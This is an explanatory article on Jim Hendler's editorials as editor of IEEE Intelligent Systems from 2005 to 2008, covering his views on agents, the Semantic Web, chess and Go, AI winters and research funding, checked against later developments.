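# Jim Hendler's editorials in IEEE Intelligent Systems on AI and society

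## What did Hendler write as editor, and for whom?

James (Jim) Hendler is an American computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and the web. From the start of 2005 to the end of 2008, he was editor in chief of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, a bimonthly magazine of applied AI. He opened nearly every issue with a letter from the editor, a signed opinion column of one to three pages. Some letters are about running the magazine, while others discuss concerns shared across the field, such as the gap between real machines and those in films, or who would continue to pay for research. He wrote them a few years before deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data) became the dominant approach in AI, so they show what a well-placed researcher thought the field was and what it needed before that change.

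Before he became editor, Hendler worked in AI planning, which aims to build programs that can work out their own sequence of actions to reach a goal. He earned a doctorate in the subject at Brown University in 1986, then taught at the University of Maryland. He also worked for DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, long a main funder of American AI research. Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. James A. Hendler*, a biography from his time as editor, lists his post there as chief scientist of the Information Systems Office. UMBC ebiquity's *James A. Hendler*, from his Maryland years, also lists a seat on the US Air Force Science Advisory Board.

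At DARPA, Hendler ran programs on intelligent agents, which are software that pursues a user's goal over time by choosing and taking actions itself. One of those programs helped fund the early Semantic Web, a project to publish data on the web in a form that lets software process its meaning. In 2001 Hendler, Ora Lassila and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, presented the project to a general audience in *Scientific American*. In January 2007, halfway through his term as editor, Hendler moved to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. He therefore wrote about funding with experience of both giving and seeking it, and he was judging his own work when he wrote about agents or the Semantic Web.

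His plainest explanation of the Semantic Web comes from one of the letters. The web developer Ian Davis copied the passage onto his blog and called the letter a must-read (Davis, 2006, *Set the Controls for the Heart of the Web*). In Hendler's example, people mean different things by the word "elephant", like the blind men in the fable who each touch a different part of the animal. But two people can agree that a particular web address, say one on Hendler's own university page that ends in "elephant", stands for one entity, and nobody will confuse that long address with the ordinary word. Berners-Lee built this into RDF, a standard format for stating data on the web. Hendler thought that unique names, with a social convention for telling them apart, could by themselves be an important addition to the web.

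An ontology is a formal, machine-readable statement of the concepts in a subject and the relations between them, such as the fact that every elephant is a mammal. In *Statement of Interest*, a short workshop piece from 2002, Hendler asked readers to hold their hands a foot apart. The right hand stood for the big, carefully constructed ontologies of traditional AI, and the left for the edge of what traditional AI would recognize, with smaller and looser ontologies in between. He then told readers to turn their heads further left and squint into the distance. The letter that Davis admired, Hendler's *The Dark Side of the Semantic Web* (2007), has a similar theme. According to its abstract, much of the exciting work was coming from the web side, which many AI researchers did not know.

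### The magazine and its readers

The IEEE Computer Society, part of a large professional organization for engineers, started the magazine in 1986 as *IEEE Expert*. The name suited a decade when commercial AI was mainly expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules taken from human specialists. The magazine has had its present name since 2001. Hendler wrote for it well before he became its editor. researchr's *IEEE Intelligent Systems* lists a 1996 article of his on intelligent agents.

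The magazine's readers were mainly researchers and engineers interested in practical uses of AI. A typical issue had a guest-edited group of papers on one theme, some news, and columns on subjects like transport or space. The issue with Hendler's letter on the dark side of the Semantic Web also had a report on AI in manufacturing at Ford. Davis, who read the magazine from outside academic AI, called it a well-respected journal, so the letters evidently had some readers beyond the laboratories.

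Most of what the magazine printed alongside Hendler's letters was refereed, meaning that other specialists checked it for errors and advised the editors on whether to print it. His *A Letter from the Editor: Avoiding Rejection* (2005) is devoted to advice on getting a paper through this process. An editor's letter, by contrast, reports no experiment and relies on the authority of the person who signs it, and readers check it after publication. Hendler's *Agents Redux* (2007) comments on the responses to a letter from the previous issue, and an article by two agent researchers, Peter McBurney and Michael Luck, appears a few pages later.

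Many of the letters are behind IEEE's paywall, and often the only free text is an abstract of a sentence or two, or a passage that someone else quoted. Several of the abstracts refer to Hendler in the third person, so the magazine's staff may have written them. The abstracts are good evidence of what a letter was about, but weaker evidence of how he argued it.

### AI as a reader knew it

By 2005, the magazine's readers worked in a field that had already been through a boom and a bust. Menzies (2003) described both in *21st-Century AI*, a guest introduction in the same magazine. By the mid-1980s, the early successes of expert systems had sharply increased attendance at AI conferences and prompted many start-ups in North America. Expectations were unrealistic, as they later were for the dot-coms, and the boom gave way to what researchers call an AI winter, a period when disappointment with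 AI leads to deep cuts in funding and interest. By 2003, Menzies thought the field had many reasons to be proud again, but used the subtitle to warn against being smug.

Tate pointed out in *The "Helpful Environment"*, written for the magazine in 2006, that AI was already helping many people regularly, partly through goods and services they used without thinking of AI. The contents pages from Hendler's four years support this, listing work on programs for planning space missions, recommender systems for online shops, tutoring software, wheelchairs that share the steering with their users, and a 2008 piece on self-driving cars. A special issue in the summer of 2006 covered machine ethics, research on building machines that take moral considerations into account when they act.

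No article title in those four volumes contains the words "neural network". Machine learning appears throughout the issues, often under the name data mining, but large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, the basis of current chatbots and AI agents) were a decade or more away.

Alonso (2002) argued in *AI and Agents*, a survey of the research, that an agent hardly deserves to be called intelligent unless it eventually performs well in an environment other than the one it was designed for. That standard helps explain why Hendler could ask, in the title of a 2007 letter, where the intelligent agents were, even though the field had produced plenty of working software.

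### What he wanted the magazine to do

In the summer of 2005 Hendler criticized the narrowness of his own field. According to the abstract of *Enlarging Our Tent* (2005), inbreeding and an ever tighter definition of "mainstream" AI were doing great harm just when AI should have been booming. In the abstract of another piece, Hendler warned that splitting into ever smaller competing societies may help locally but is "the kiss of death" for the field as a whole and its future funding. He wanted the existing subfields to come together and find out what the "intelligent systems elephant" is really like, an allusion to the parable of the blind men. He did not want to found a new community, because that would be one more splinter.

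The magazine published work on a wide range of subjects under Hendler, including computational humor, politeness, dancing robots and railway systems, though guest editors chose much of it. It is less clear whether this range attracted the people he was complaining about. Daniel Zeng became editor in 2013, and his plans for the magazine in *Editorial Reflections and Planning for the Future* (Zeng, 2013) included closer connections with mainstream AI communities and more writing by people in industry. The plan for closer connections could mean either that the mainstream had stayed narrow or that the magazine had drifted away from it.

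Hendler's *Systems, Systematically Speaking* (2005) praised applied papers that show why a project is interesting and explain the process and results well enough to give readers a head start on using the technique elsewhere. He pointed to the papers in that issue as examples, including ones on a network of Earth-observing sensors that runs itself and a program that generates Chinese calligraphy. This is a modest and sensible standard for a magazine whose readers build things, because a paper that only reports a success gives them nothing to reuse.

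Three more letters concern the direction of the magazine, and less of their content is public. Hendler's first, *Impact and Action*, was a three-page letter in the January/February 2005 issue. Its title and page numbers are listed in *IEEE Intelligent Systems, Volume 20, 2005* on dblp, a standard computer science bibliography. A year later, *Revising Our Mission* (2006) reported highlights from that year's editorial board meeting so that readers could see where the magazine was going. Its index terms include "mission statement" and "impact factor", a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, so the board probably discussed both. *The State of the Magazine* (2006), published at the end of that year, looked back on his first two years as editor.

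### The fiftieth anniversary

2006 was the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth summer workshop, the 1956 meeting in New Hampshire that most people treat as the start of AI as a field. Hendler opened his May/June letter that year, which Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, by allowing that Dartmouth may have been only the party celebrating the birth, since there had been earlier workshops on machine intelligence and Alan Turing had proposed his imitation game in 1950.

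Hendler first thought of filling an issue with recollections, as other AI journals were doing. He changed his mind when he considered how exciting the early days must have been, before anyone had talked of an AI winter. He was rude about a recent American Association for Artificial Intelligence symposium titled "What Went Wrong and Why?", which he thought foolish. He admired AI's founders for setting out to learn what intelligence is, using computers weaker than the chip in a microwave oven.

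In *Introducing the Future of AI* (2006), Hendler explained that the magazine had invited well-known AI scientists to speculate about where the field was going and how it might get there. The contributors included Oliver Selfridge on learning, Raj Reddy on robotics in support of society, Karen Spärck Jones on collective intelligence, and Berners-Lee with two colleagues on the Semantic Web. Some of them were more sober than Hendler. In *Evolution, Sociobiology, and the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Waltz (2006) predicted that we would "get the AI that people are willing to pay for", meaning many specialized applications long before human-level general intelligence. In the near term he expected mostly "cognitive prostheses", systems that do well what people do badly or dislike doing. Later that year, in *Puppetry vs. Creationism*, Hayes-Roth (2006) described AI's first fifty years as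 an effort to program computers to do tasks that only humans had been able to do, which then turned into a race to match or beat human performance. That article appeared in the only issue of Hendler's term without a letter from him.

Directly after the anniversary letter, the magazine printed "AI's 10 to Watch", a list of promising young researchers, which researchr credits to David Waltz. Hendler's name is on the next list, in May/June 2008. dblp's *IEEE Intelligent Systems, Volume 23, 2008* lists the ten as Anat Levin, Boris Motik, Brian Milch, Dmitri Dolgov, Erik Sudderth, Jennifer Neville, Louis-Philippe Morency, Luis von Ahn, Peter Mika and Philipp Cimiano. At least two became well known outside research, Dolgov as co-chief executive of the self-driving car company Waymo and von Ahn as a founder of the language-learning company Duolingo.

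### The letters, issue by issue

The other letters cover a wider range of topics. *I'm Sorry, Dave...* (2005) compares two films about thinking machines. In *Fly, But Not Like an Eagle* (2006) and *Computers Play Chess; Humans Play Go* (2006), Hendler asks what AI researchers could still learn about human thought. He discusses funding in *Fathoming Funding* (2005) and returns to it in 2008, along with the fear of another AI winter. A three-part series covers academic publishing.

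The bibliographies dblp and researchr together list 23 letters, six a year except in 2006. The 2007 letters are in dblp's *IEEE Intelligent Systems, Volume 22, 2007*. The subject lines in the table come from the abstracts, and a dash means that only the title is given.

| Issue | Title | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan/Feb 2005 | Impact and Action | – |
| Mar/Apr 2005 | Fathoming Funding | AI researchers must stick together to cope with funding trends |
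| May/Jun 2005 | Systems, Systematically Speaking | What makes a good article about a system |
| Jul/Aug 2005 | Enlarging Our Tent | The harm done by a narrowing "mainstream" |
| Sep/Oct 2005 | A Letter from the Editor: Avoiding Rejection | How to improve a paper's chances |
| Nov/Dec 2005 | I'm Sorry, Dave... | *2001* and *Stealth* as measures of AI's progress |
| Jan/Feb 2006 | Fly, But Not Like an Eagle | Human intelligence in the light of 50 years of AI |
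| Mar/Apr 2006 | Revising Our Mission | Highlights of the editorial board meeting |
| May/Jun 2006 | Introducing the Future of AI | Invited speculation on where AI is headed |
| Jul/Aug 2006 | Computers Play Chess; Humans Play Go | Combining known methods to study neglected parts of thought |
| Nov/Dec 2006 | The State of the Magazine | His first two years as editor |
| Jan/Feb 2007 | The Dark Side of the Semantic Web | The web work that AI researchers overlook |
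| Mar/Apr 2007 | Department of Redundancy Department? | – |
| May/Jun 2007 | Where Are All the Intelligent Agents? | – |
| Jul/Aug 2007 | Agents Redux | Responses to the May/June letter |
| Sep/Oct 2007 | Reinventing Academic Publishing, Part 1 | – |
| Nov/Dec 2007 | Reinventing Academic Publishing, Part 2 | – |
| Jan/Feb 2008 | Reinventing Academic Publishing, Part 3 | – |
| Mar/Apr 2008 | Avoiding Another AI Winter | – |
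| May/Jun 2008 | A New Portrait of the Semantic Web in Action | – |
| Jul/Aug 2008 | Why It Matters (with Jie Bao) | – |
| Sep/Oct 2008 | We've Come a Long Way, Maybe ... | – |
| Nov/Dec 2008 | Why Do We Need Intelligent Systems? | Farewell, and why the magazine still matters to AI researchers |

Hendler said goodbye in the last of these, *Why Do We Need Intelligent Systems?* (2008), and has looked back on the job at least twice since. Wang (2010) gathered past editors' memories for the magazine's 25th anniversary in *Recollections of People and Ideas*, and O'Leary, Hendler and colleagues (2025) did the same for the 40th in *Reflections From Former EICs*. The public abstracts describe the occasion but not the memories, which are in the full text.

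## How far did he think AI fell short of what people imagined?

As editor, Hendler compared real AI with the thinking machines in films, with human players of board games, and with the software agents that he and his colleagues had promised. He thought, correctly, that the field had made progress but still had a long way to go. He was less accurate about how researchers would close the gap. Within ten years a computer mastered Go, which he had described as a game humans still played better, and researchers eventually built useful agents without the ontologies he had expected agents to need.

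### Films

In *I'm Sorry, Dave...*, his letter at the end of 2005, Hendler compared *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) with *Stealth*, a thriller from the summer of 2005, to illustrate how far AI had come and how far it still had to go. The letter's title comes from the line the computer HAL 9000 speaks in *2001* when it refuses to let an astronaut back into the ship. In *Stealth*, lightning rewires the AI that flies an unmanned fighter jet, and the jet sets out to destroy a city. Popular Science's *Trust Me–I'm a Robot* (2005) described the jet's AI as essentially HAL again and said Hollywood had offered little new thinking on the subject. If so, the imagined machine had hardly changed in 37 years, which made it a convenient standard for measuring progress in real AI.

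HAL plays chess, talks in fluent English and runs a spacecraft. Hendler does not specify in his abstract which of these abilities AI still lacked, but IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. No program in 2005 could hold a conversation like HAL's, though large language models now do so routinely.

In his next letter, *Fly, But Not Like an Eagle*, Hendler proposed using what AI had taught researchers to re-examine human intelligence. The letter's index terms include birds, aerodynamics and Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer who, shortly before the Wright brothers flew, doubted that flying machines were practical. Hendler was probably drawing on AI researchers' long-standing argument that a machine might think without copying a brain, just as aircraft fly without flapping their wings. The same month, he wrote an opinion piece on the future of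 AI for the trade magazine *Electronic Design*, according to the University of Maryland's *Hendler writes op-ed on the future of artificial intelligence* (2006).

### Chess and Go

In *Computers Play Chess; Humans Play Go*, from the summer of 2006, Hendler wanted AI researchers to explore the parts of human intelligence they had neglected, "the stuff at the heart of human thought". To do that, he argued, they should stop looking for new ways to solve well-defined problems and combine what they already knew how to do, to see whether this helped them explore larger and more diverse problems.

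Go is an odd example for this argument, because it is as well defined as chess, with fixed rules and a clear winner. In 2006, though, the method that had won at chess did not work for Go.

A chess program looks ahead by trying each legal move, then each possible reply, and so on, and scoring the positions it reaches. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead (two by each player) means checking about 1.5 million sequences. A typical Go position offers about 250, which makes nearly 4 billion sequences at the same depth. Go positions are also harder to score. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces. In Go all the stones are alike, and a stone's value depends on the pattern around it, which the players may not settle until dozens of moves later.

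In August 2006, the Taipei Times quoted a researcher who estimated that a chess-like approach to Go would need about 10<sup>27</sup> times as much computing as chess. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that is about 90 doublings, or 135 years, so the researcher thought such a program might arrive in the 22nd century. In *Notch one more for computers*, Wei repeats a 1997 forecast that it would take a hundred years, "maybe even longer".

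These forecasts assumed that programs would keep playing Go the way they played chess. But the Taipei Times also described a Microsoft team that had collected about 180,000 professional games so that its program could learn from them how to choose moves. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo took this idea much further. Its neural networks first learned from human games which moves were worth considering. The program then improved by playing against itself and learned to estimate who was winning, so its search could ignore most of the possible moves. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

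This result is evidence both for and against Hendler's view. The people who made the advance were working on the kind of well-defined problem he wanted the field to leave behind. But they made it by combining search, neural networks and learning by trial and error, all of which researchers knew about in 2006. AlphaGo could also only play Go, so his complaint about the narrowness of such problems still stood.

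### Dungeons & Dragons

In *Computers Play Go, Computers Play Chess, Humans Play Dungeons and Dragons*, Ellis and Hendler (2017) wrote that AlphaGo's win left researchers needing new challenges. They proposed human-oriented games such as Dungeons & Dragons as "a true challenge for the next decade". Simon Ellis, who had just completed a doctorate on game-playing programs at Rensselaer, believed that an artificial character able to role-play well would perhaps be the closest thing yet to a generally intelligent system.

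In Dungeons & Dragons, each player speaks and acts for one character in a shared story. Another player, the Dungeon Master, narrates the world and plays the monsters, and dice decide whether risky actions succeed. Callison-Burch, Tomar and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Dungeons and Dragons as a Dialog Challenge for Artificial Intelligence* that chess and Go are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, nothing depends on chance, and both players see everything. Dungeons & Dragons is played through language, and a program would have to follow a conversation between several people, keep track of the state of the world, tell a story, and plan its battles.

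The language came first, and halfway through Ellis and Hendler's decade a program could already write a believable next line. Callison-Burch and colleagues trained a Google language model further on nearly 900 games that people had played in writing on a web forum. Six raters, five of whom had played the game, then judged the model's next contribution to a conversation. About 90% of its contributions made sense, compared with 92% of the real players' contributions and 81% of the model's before the extra training. The raters found the trained model's contributions slightly less interesting than the players', at 3.9 against 4.2 on a ten-point scale.

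Keeping the game going is harder for language models. For *Setting the DC*, Ziyi Zeng, Shengqi Li and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which language models play the heroes, the monsters and the Dungeon Master in combat. The models must look up facts and act through software functions that apply the official rules, so they cannot make up the results. Petrova (2026), in *Researchers are using Dungeons & Dragons to find the breaking points*, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku was the most reliable of the three models compared over 27 scenarios, followed by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. But all three made more mistakes as play went on, such as attacking an enemy that was already dead. They had less trouble with the acting. According to UC San Diego's *From Chatbots to Dice Rolls*, goblins taunted their opponents mid-fight, and paladins made heroic speeches for no reason while stepping into the line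 of fire.

None of those three was a leading model by the time the study came out, and other tests used much smaller ones. Delafuente, Honraopatil and Martin (2025), in *Does Reasoning Help LLM Agents Play Dungeons and Dragons?*, had two small models choose a player's next action and write it as a command for a game-running program. The model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning did worse. With improved instructions, 72% of its commands referred to attacks, spells and targets that existed in the game, against 87% for the other model. In one case, it treated a sample longbow attack in the instructions as a hint and had a badly wounded spellcaster with 18 spells available attack with a dagger.

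The best evidence on stronger models comes from *DungeonBench* (Ismayilov, Kara and Oktay, July 2026), which gave models complete information about each battle and a list of every legal option, and had them play against a simple rule-based opponent. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 83% of single fights and GPT-5.5 won 82%. *DungeonBench* also linked three to five fights into a "day", in which wounds and used-up spells carried over from one fight to the next. The same two models again did best, but each got through only two of the five days. A day takes well over 300 decisions, compared with about 100 for a single fight, and a powerful spell used to win an easy fight may be unavailable when the boss appears.

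Five days with one attempt at each is a small sample, and newer models have come out since. The kinds of failure are more informative than the scores. Ismayilov and colleagues counted 76 lost single fights across five models. The whole party died in 38, and in another 25 the party was largely unharmed but missed its objective or lost a race to it. On one of the linked days, every model kept its party alive and still failed. The models were given all the facts and often fought well, but did not keep working toward the objective.

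To score the game, however, the researchers had to turn it into a well-defined problem. *DungeonBench* leaves out social interaction, open-ended exploration, storytelling, and even illusion spells whose value depends on what a monster believes. The simulator behind *Setting the DC* also covers only combat. These are sensible choices for a benchmark, but they remove much of what makes the game a human one. The closest thing to a study of the whole game is *Co-Creativity at the Table* (Dodd and Brown, 2026), which analyzed three seasons of a podcast in which people play with AI. It found many parts of the game where AI succeeds and others where it is less appropriate, and gave no score.

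Hendler's argument therefore still holds in a weaker form, even though computers now win at Go. He was right that a program could win at a board game without being capable of most human thought, and that a messier game would expose different weaknesses. He was too confident in combining existing methods. Most of the range AI has gained since then came from training one kind of network on a very large amount of text. Still, the systems that play Dungeons & Dragons pair such a network with a conventional program that handles the rules, which is the sort of combination he had in mind.

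### Where were the agents?

The 2001 article in *Scientific American* had given the public a detailed picture of an intelligent agent. In the scene that *Software Agents (image)* reproduces with its caption, Lucy asks her agent to find a physical therapy clinic for her mother. The agent uses ontologies at every step. It follows links in her request to ontologies that define the key terms, gets information about the treatment from Lucy's computer and her brother Pete's, then looks for a clinic that meets the family's criteria and has open appointments that suit them both.

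In *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?* (2007), Hendler observed that there had been much research and talk about agents but few real-world implementations. The one-sentence abstract gives little explanation, but his earlier work suggests some reasons. Around 2001, he agreed with a skeptical colleague that the infrastructure for agents was not in place, but thought the colleague was far too pessimistic about how long agents would take, because a standard language for web ontologies was starting to emerge. He also thought that for many users, labeling data for machines would have to take no extra effort, as a by-product of normal computer use.

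The standard language, OWL, was finished in 2004. The 2007 letter's index terms include it, along with web services and DARPA's agent programs. So an important piece of the missing infrastructure now existed, but the agents had still not appeared. Asking why was awkward for a former funder of agent research, and it is to Hendler's credit that he did.

In *I'm Squinting… But No Agents So Far*, the web developer Ladd defined an agent as a program that reasons about the world and works toward its goals over a long time without direct human control. A program that only repeats a Google search and reports new results would not count. Ladd wanted an agent that would book a dental appointment every six months and move it if something important came up. Ladd thought such agents did not exist because real life was too vague and messy to put into a language that programs could process. Two people would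 understand the dental request after a question or two, but a computer could not yet handle a task worded that loosely.

The magazine printed several readers' answers in its next issue, as *The Challenge of Finding Intelligent Agents* (2007). A few pages later, in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, McBurney and Luck (2007) rejected the premise that agents were missing and asserted that agent technologies were pervasive. Yet in the earlier *Impact for Agents*, Wagner, Gasser, Luck and colleagues had written that the tremendous growth in agent research had not led to matching growth in commercial applications. Agents may have spread in the meantime, but it is more likely that the two papers were counting different things.

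Researchers had known for years that they had no agreed definition of an agent. Willison (2024) quotes a 1994 warning by the agent researcher Michael Wooldridge, who thought this might not matter as long as people were building useful applications, but feared that "agent" could become a "noise" term. Luck also paid particular attention to the problem in *From definition to deployment*. Without a shared definition, McBurney and Luck could have agreed with Hendler about every program in use in 2007 and still disagreed with him about agents. They were probably right if an agent is any software component that makes some decisions for itself, since such components were at work inside many systems whose users never noticed them, but Hendler was right if an agent has to take a goal from an ordinary person and pursue it across the open web.

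The abstract of *Agents Redux*, Hendler's one-page response to the replies, contains no verdict. But Hendler had the stronger argument on the point that mattered to the public, because the 2001 article had promised people an agent like Lucy's, and they did not have one.

### The agents that came

As late as 2021, Kirrane wrote in *Intelligent Software Web Agents* that the original vision of the Semantic Web, in which agents would act automatically on machine-readable web data, had yet to be realized. According to *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), a history of the subject, the main obstacle was a lack of incentives. Labeling data on a large scale was extremely expensive, and no business model justified the cost. So the labeling never became free, as Hendler had said it must for many users. The history also lists a technical obstacle, which was that programs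 that reason by strict logic could not cope with a web full of errors, gaps and contradictions.

The agents of 2026 run large language models in a loop. The model reads an instruction in ordinary language, chooses an action such as opening a page or running a program, reads the result, and repeats until it marks the task finished. People now use such agents every day, especially to write software. An agent could handle Lucy's request by reading the clinics' normal web pages, so the clinics would not have to label anything. It also would not need a precise request, which removes the obstacle Ladd described. Ladd's explanation has therefore held up better than the view that agents mainly lacked ontologies.

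The new agents also come closer to Alonso's standard of doing well outside the environment an agent was designed for. The models in *DungeonBench* are general-purpose, and the best won about four in five fights.

The ontology-based design offered reliability. A program that reasons from explicit facts can show which facts led to its conclusion, and if its records list a goblin as dead, it will not attack the goblin. A language model can lose track of such a fact in a long conversation. *A Dungeon Master as a long-horizon agent* describes chat programs that set a scene convincingly and run it well for a while, then contradict themselves, ramble and get the rules wrong. Engineers now partly address this by keeping the facts in a separate program that the model must consult, as Zeng and Li's team did with the rules of combat. So even the new agents do better when someone has described part of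 the world in a form that machines can process, although that form is rarely an ontology.

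## Why did he warn of another AI winter, and was he right?

Hendler wrote about funding in his second letter as editor, *Fathoming Funding*, in the spring of 2005. According to the one-sentence abstract, he thought AI researchers would need to stick together to cope with funding trends. The abstract does not specify the trends, but the index terms include genomics, bioinformatics and interdisciplinary research, and American computer scientists were publicly arguing with DARPA at the time.

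The argument was about DARPA's funding for computer science at universities, which fell 43% between fiscal years 2001 and 2004, from $214 million to $123 million, while the agency's total spending on computer science rose from $546 million to $583 million. DARPA compiled these figures for Congress, and they appear in *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), the record of a House Committee on Science hearing that May. Researchers also complained that DARPA was classifying more of its work and deciding every 12 to 18 months whether to continue a project, which is too often for basic research (research that seeks new knowledge rather than a particular product).

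*Computing Research Gains Congressional Focus* (Harsha, 2005) lists DARPA's five reasons for the fall. Two were that a supercomputing program had moved from research to construction and that research into intelligent software had matured into "integration". Hendler's readers are unlikely to have welcomed the reason about intelligent software, since it implied that research on their subject was largely finished. Hendler was still asking where the intelligent agents were two years later.

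The obvious alternative was the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supplied 86% of federal money for fundamental computer science research at universities, according to Koch and Pazzani's *An Analysis of CISE Funding in FY 2005*. Its computing budget doubled between 1999 and 2005, but applications grew faster. IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* reports that the NSF had once funded 30–35% of computing proposals, but only 16% in 2004 and 21% in 2005. A typical grant was $150,000 or less, enough to pay one professor for the summer and a couple of graduate students.

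DARPA was still investing in AI, though. *DARPA's Impact on AI* (Brachman, Gunning and Burke, 2020) describes large new projects from 2002 on, including a software assistant that led to Apple's Siri and a series of races for driverless cars. In the first race, in 2004, no car lasted 30 minutes. A year later, five finished a desert course of more than 130 miles. Sebastian Thrun, whose Stanford team won, later started Google's self-driving car project. He gives much of the credit to DARPA's director, Tony Tether, who also had to defend the university cuts before Congress. So AI as a whole was not obviously losing support in these years, but open-ended university research was losing it, and Hendler thought the rest of the field depended on that research.

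### How he explained the last winter

In *Avoiding Another AI Winter*, Hendler (2008) asked whether AI was headed for another winter and answered in its abstract, "Not if we take action now." Wilson (2025) gives the fullest public account of Hendler's reasoning in *NLP Meets the World*, which advises language researchers on talking to journalists. A 2014 version of Wikipedia's article *AI winter* adds some of the steps in his argument. Both mostly paraphrase Hendler and quote only a few of his words.

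Hendler's explanation begins with cuts in American government funding for AI in the 1970s. The cuts did little damage at first because already approved projects ran for another five to ten years. Meanwhile, companies turned earlier research into expert systems. These were brittle, meaning they could make absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules. He argued that by the late 1980s there was no new basic research to draw on, so nobody could improve the systems enough to overcome this brittleness and keep the money coming.

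He also blamed AI researchers. Expert systems succeeded in industry, but researchers "disowned" them in favor of topics where they had made less progress, which left the field with little to show its funders.

The other cause he gave was that hardware became much cheaper and easier to own. Wilson says this upset the balance of power within research. The Wikipedia article links the change to the makers of Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the main AI programming language. In 1987 buyers switched to ordinary workstations, and the Lisp machine industry, worth half a billion dollars, collapsed within a year.

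### The Lighthill report

Hendler explained the cuts of the 1970s by quoting a 1973 report by the British mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of AI had "produced the major impact that was then promised". British support for AI shrank to a few universities. Hendler wrote that this "created a bow-wave effect that led to funding cuts across Europe".

Historians now describe the Lighthill report as a more local affair. Thomas Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. Agar found in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council steered Lighthill at the start, and that Lighthill had always believed the best research stays close to practical problems. Menzies reprints a story from John McCarthy, one of AI's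 founders, about debating the report with Lighthill, an expert on fluids. When McCarthy pointed out that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it, Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence.

Haigh thinks it is unclear whether the report caused cuts abroad. In the United States, Congress had separately barred DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose. Haigh also doubts that the 1970s were a winter, because membership of the leading computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, though, and Haigh accepts that the few famous laboratories may have suffered. This doubt does little harm to Hendler's main argument, which needs cuts in the 1970s but not a collapse. His claim that the report's effects spread across Europe looks more doubtful.

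### Inflated promises and brittle programs

Most other writers start their explanation of AI winters with hype. *A brief history of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2021) notes that AI collapsed twice, both times after a period of popular success. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) traces overconfident predictions back to the start of the field and says expert systems often could not cope with new situations. On this view, funders withdrew after the programs disappointed people. Hendler thought the funders had withdrawn first, and that this was why nobody could fix the programs.

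The two explanations lead to different advice. If exaggeration caused the winter, researchers should promise less. If neglect caused it, governments should fund more basic research, and researchers should take more credit for what already works.

The evidence from the 1980s mostly supports the hype explanation. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports that Digital Equipment Corporation, which had the best-known expert system, employed 59 technical staff in 1989 to maintain its systems and their rules. Few companies could afford that. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, adds that expert systems often helped with only a small part of a job. Diagnosis, for example, takes up little of a doctor's time. More basic research in 1975 probably would not have solved that problem.

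AI research was also well funded during the boom. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative had spent $100 million by 1985, according to the Wikipedia article. In 1987 a new manager dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. Cyc, which tried to cure brittleness by writing down everyday knowledge in a form that programs could use, received more than $500 million by Haigh's account. It still exists, with 30 million rules, but never achieved what its founder had hoped.

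Hendler's argument is stronger for neural networks, which eventually made AI much less brittle by learning from data. Researchers struggled to find major funding for them in the 1970s and early 1980s, so more patient funding might have led to deep learning sooner. But funders would have had to support people whose approach the leading AI laboratories rejected. According to a summary in Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh even sees a benefit in the winter, because a loss of faith in the dominant approaches made room for new ideas.

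### The forecast

In 2008 Hendler thought the pattern was repeating. According to the Wikipedia article, he saw American and European funders moving money toward applications and joint work with older sciences such as bioinformatics. That same month, insideHPC's *Ars Technica on DARPA's contribution to the recent CS funding drop* (2008) relayed a similar complaint about DARPA's "flight from university-led basic research". Hendler had been more optimistic in 1999, when he and a colleague, Devika Subramanian, announced in an AI newsletter that "Spring is here!"

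If cuts take five to ten years to hurt AI, those of 2001–2004 should have done so between about 2006 and 2014. This roughly fits the Wikipedia article's report that he expected a winter in the 2010s.

Neither the abstract, Wilson, nor the Wikipedia article specifies what action Hendler wanted. Judging by his diagnosis, he probably wanted governments to restore basic research and AI researchers to stand by their successes.

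No general winter came. Neural networks made a breakthrough in computer vision in 2012, and the boom that followed was the largest in AI's history. Senator puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, compared with about $1 billion in 1985, at the height of enthusiasm for expert systems. Even after adjusting for inflation, the 2024 figure is more than 80 times as large. Public funding grew too, at least in Europe. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI under pressure*, the European Research Council has put over €2 billion into AI research since 2007, and AI's share of its projects had reached nearly 15% by 2021.

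Hendler may have been warning of a new winter before the old one was over. Haigh describes a slump of two decades, and found that in 2010 English-language texts mentioned AI less than a third as often as at the peak, with the rate still falling. Researchers seem to have kept working in the field, since Menzies's figures show stable attendance at the main American AI conference from 1995. Either way, AI's fortunes improved during the decade for which Hendler feared a new winter.

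Hendler predicted a winter only if nobody acted, so the AI boom would refute him only if nobody had. There is little sign that anyone acted because of his warning. Congress gave the NSF an extra $3 billion in 2009, but as part of a package to fight the recession. Most of the money for the boom came from companies, not from the agencies Hendler was worried about. Companies could build on existing ideas, because neural networks were decades old and had mainly lacked enough data and computing power. Basic research did lead to products, as Hendler said, but it took much longer than he assumed, and a few lean years for universities did not stop it.

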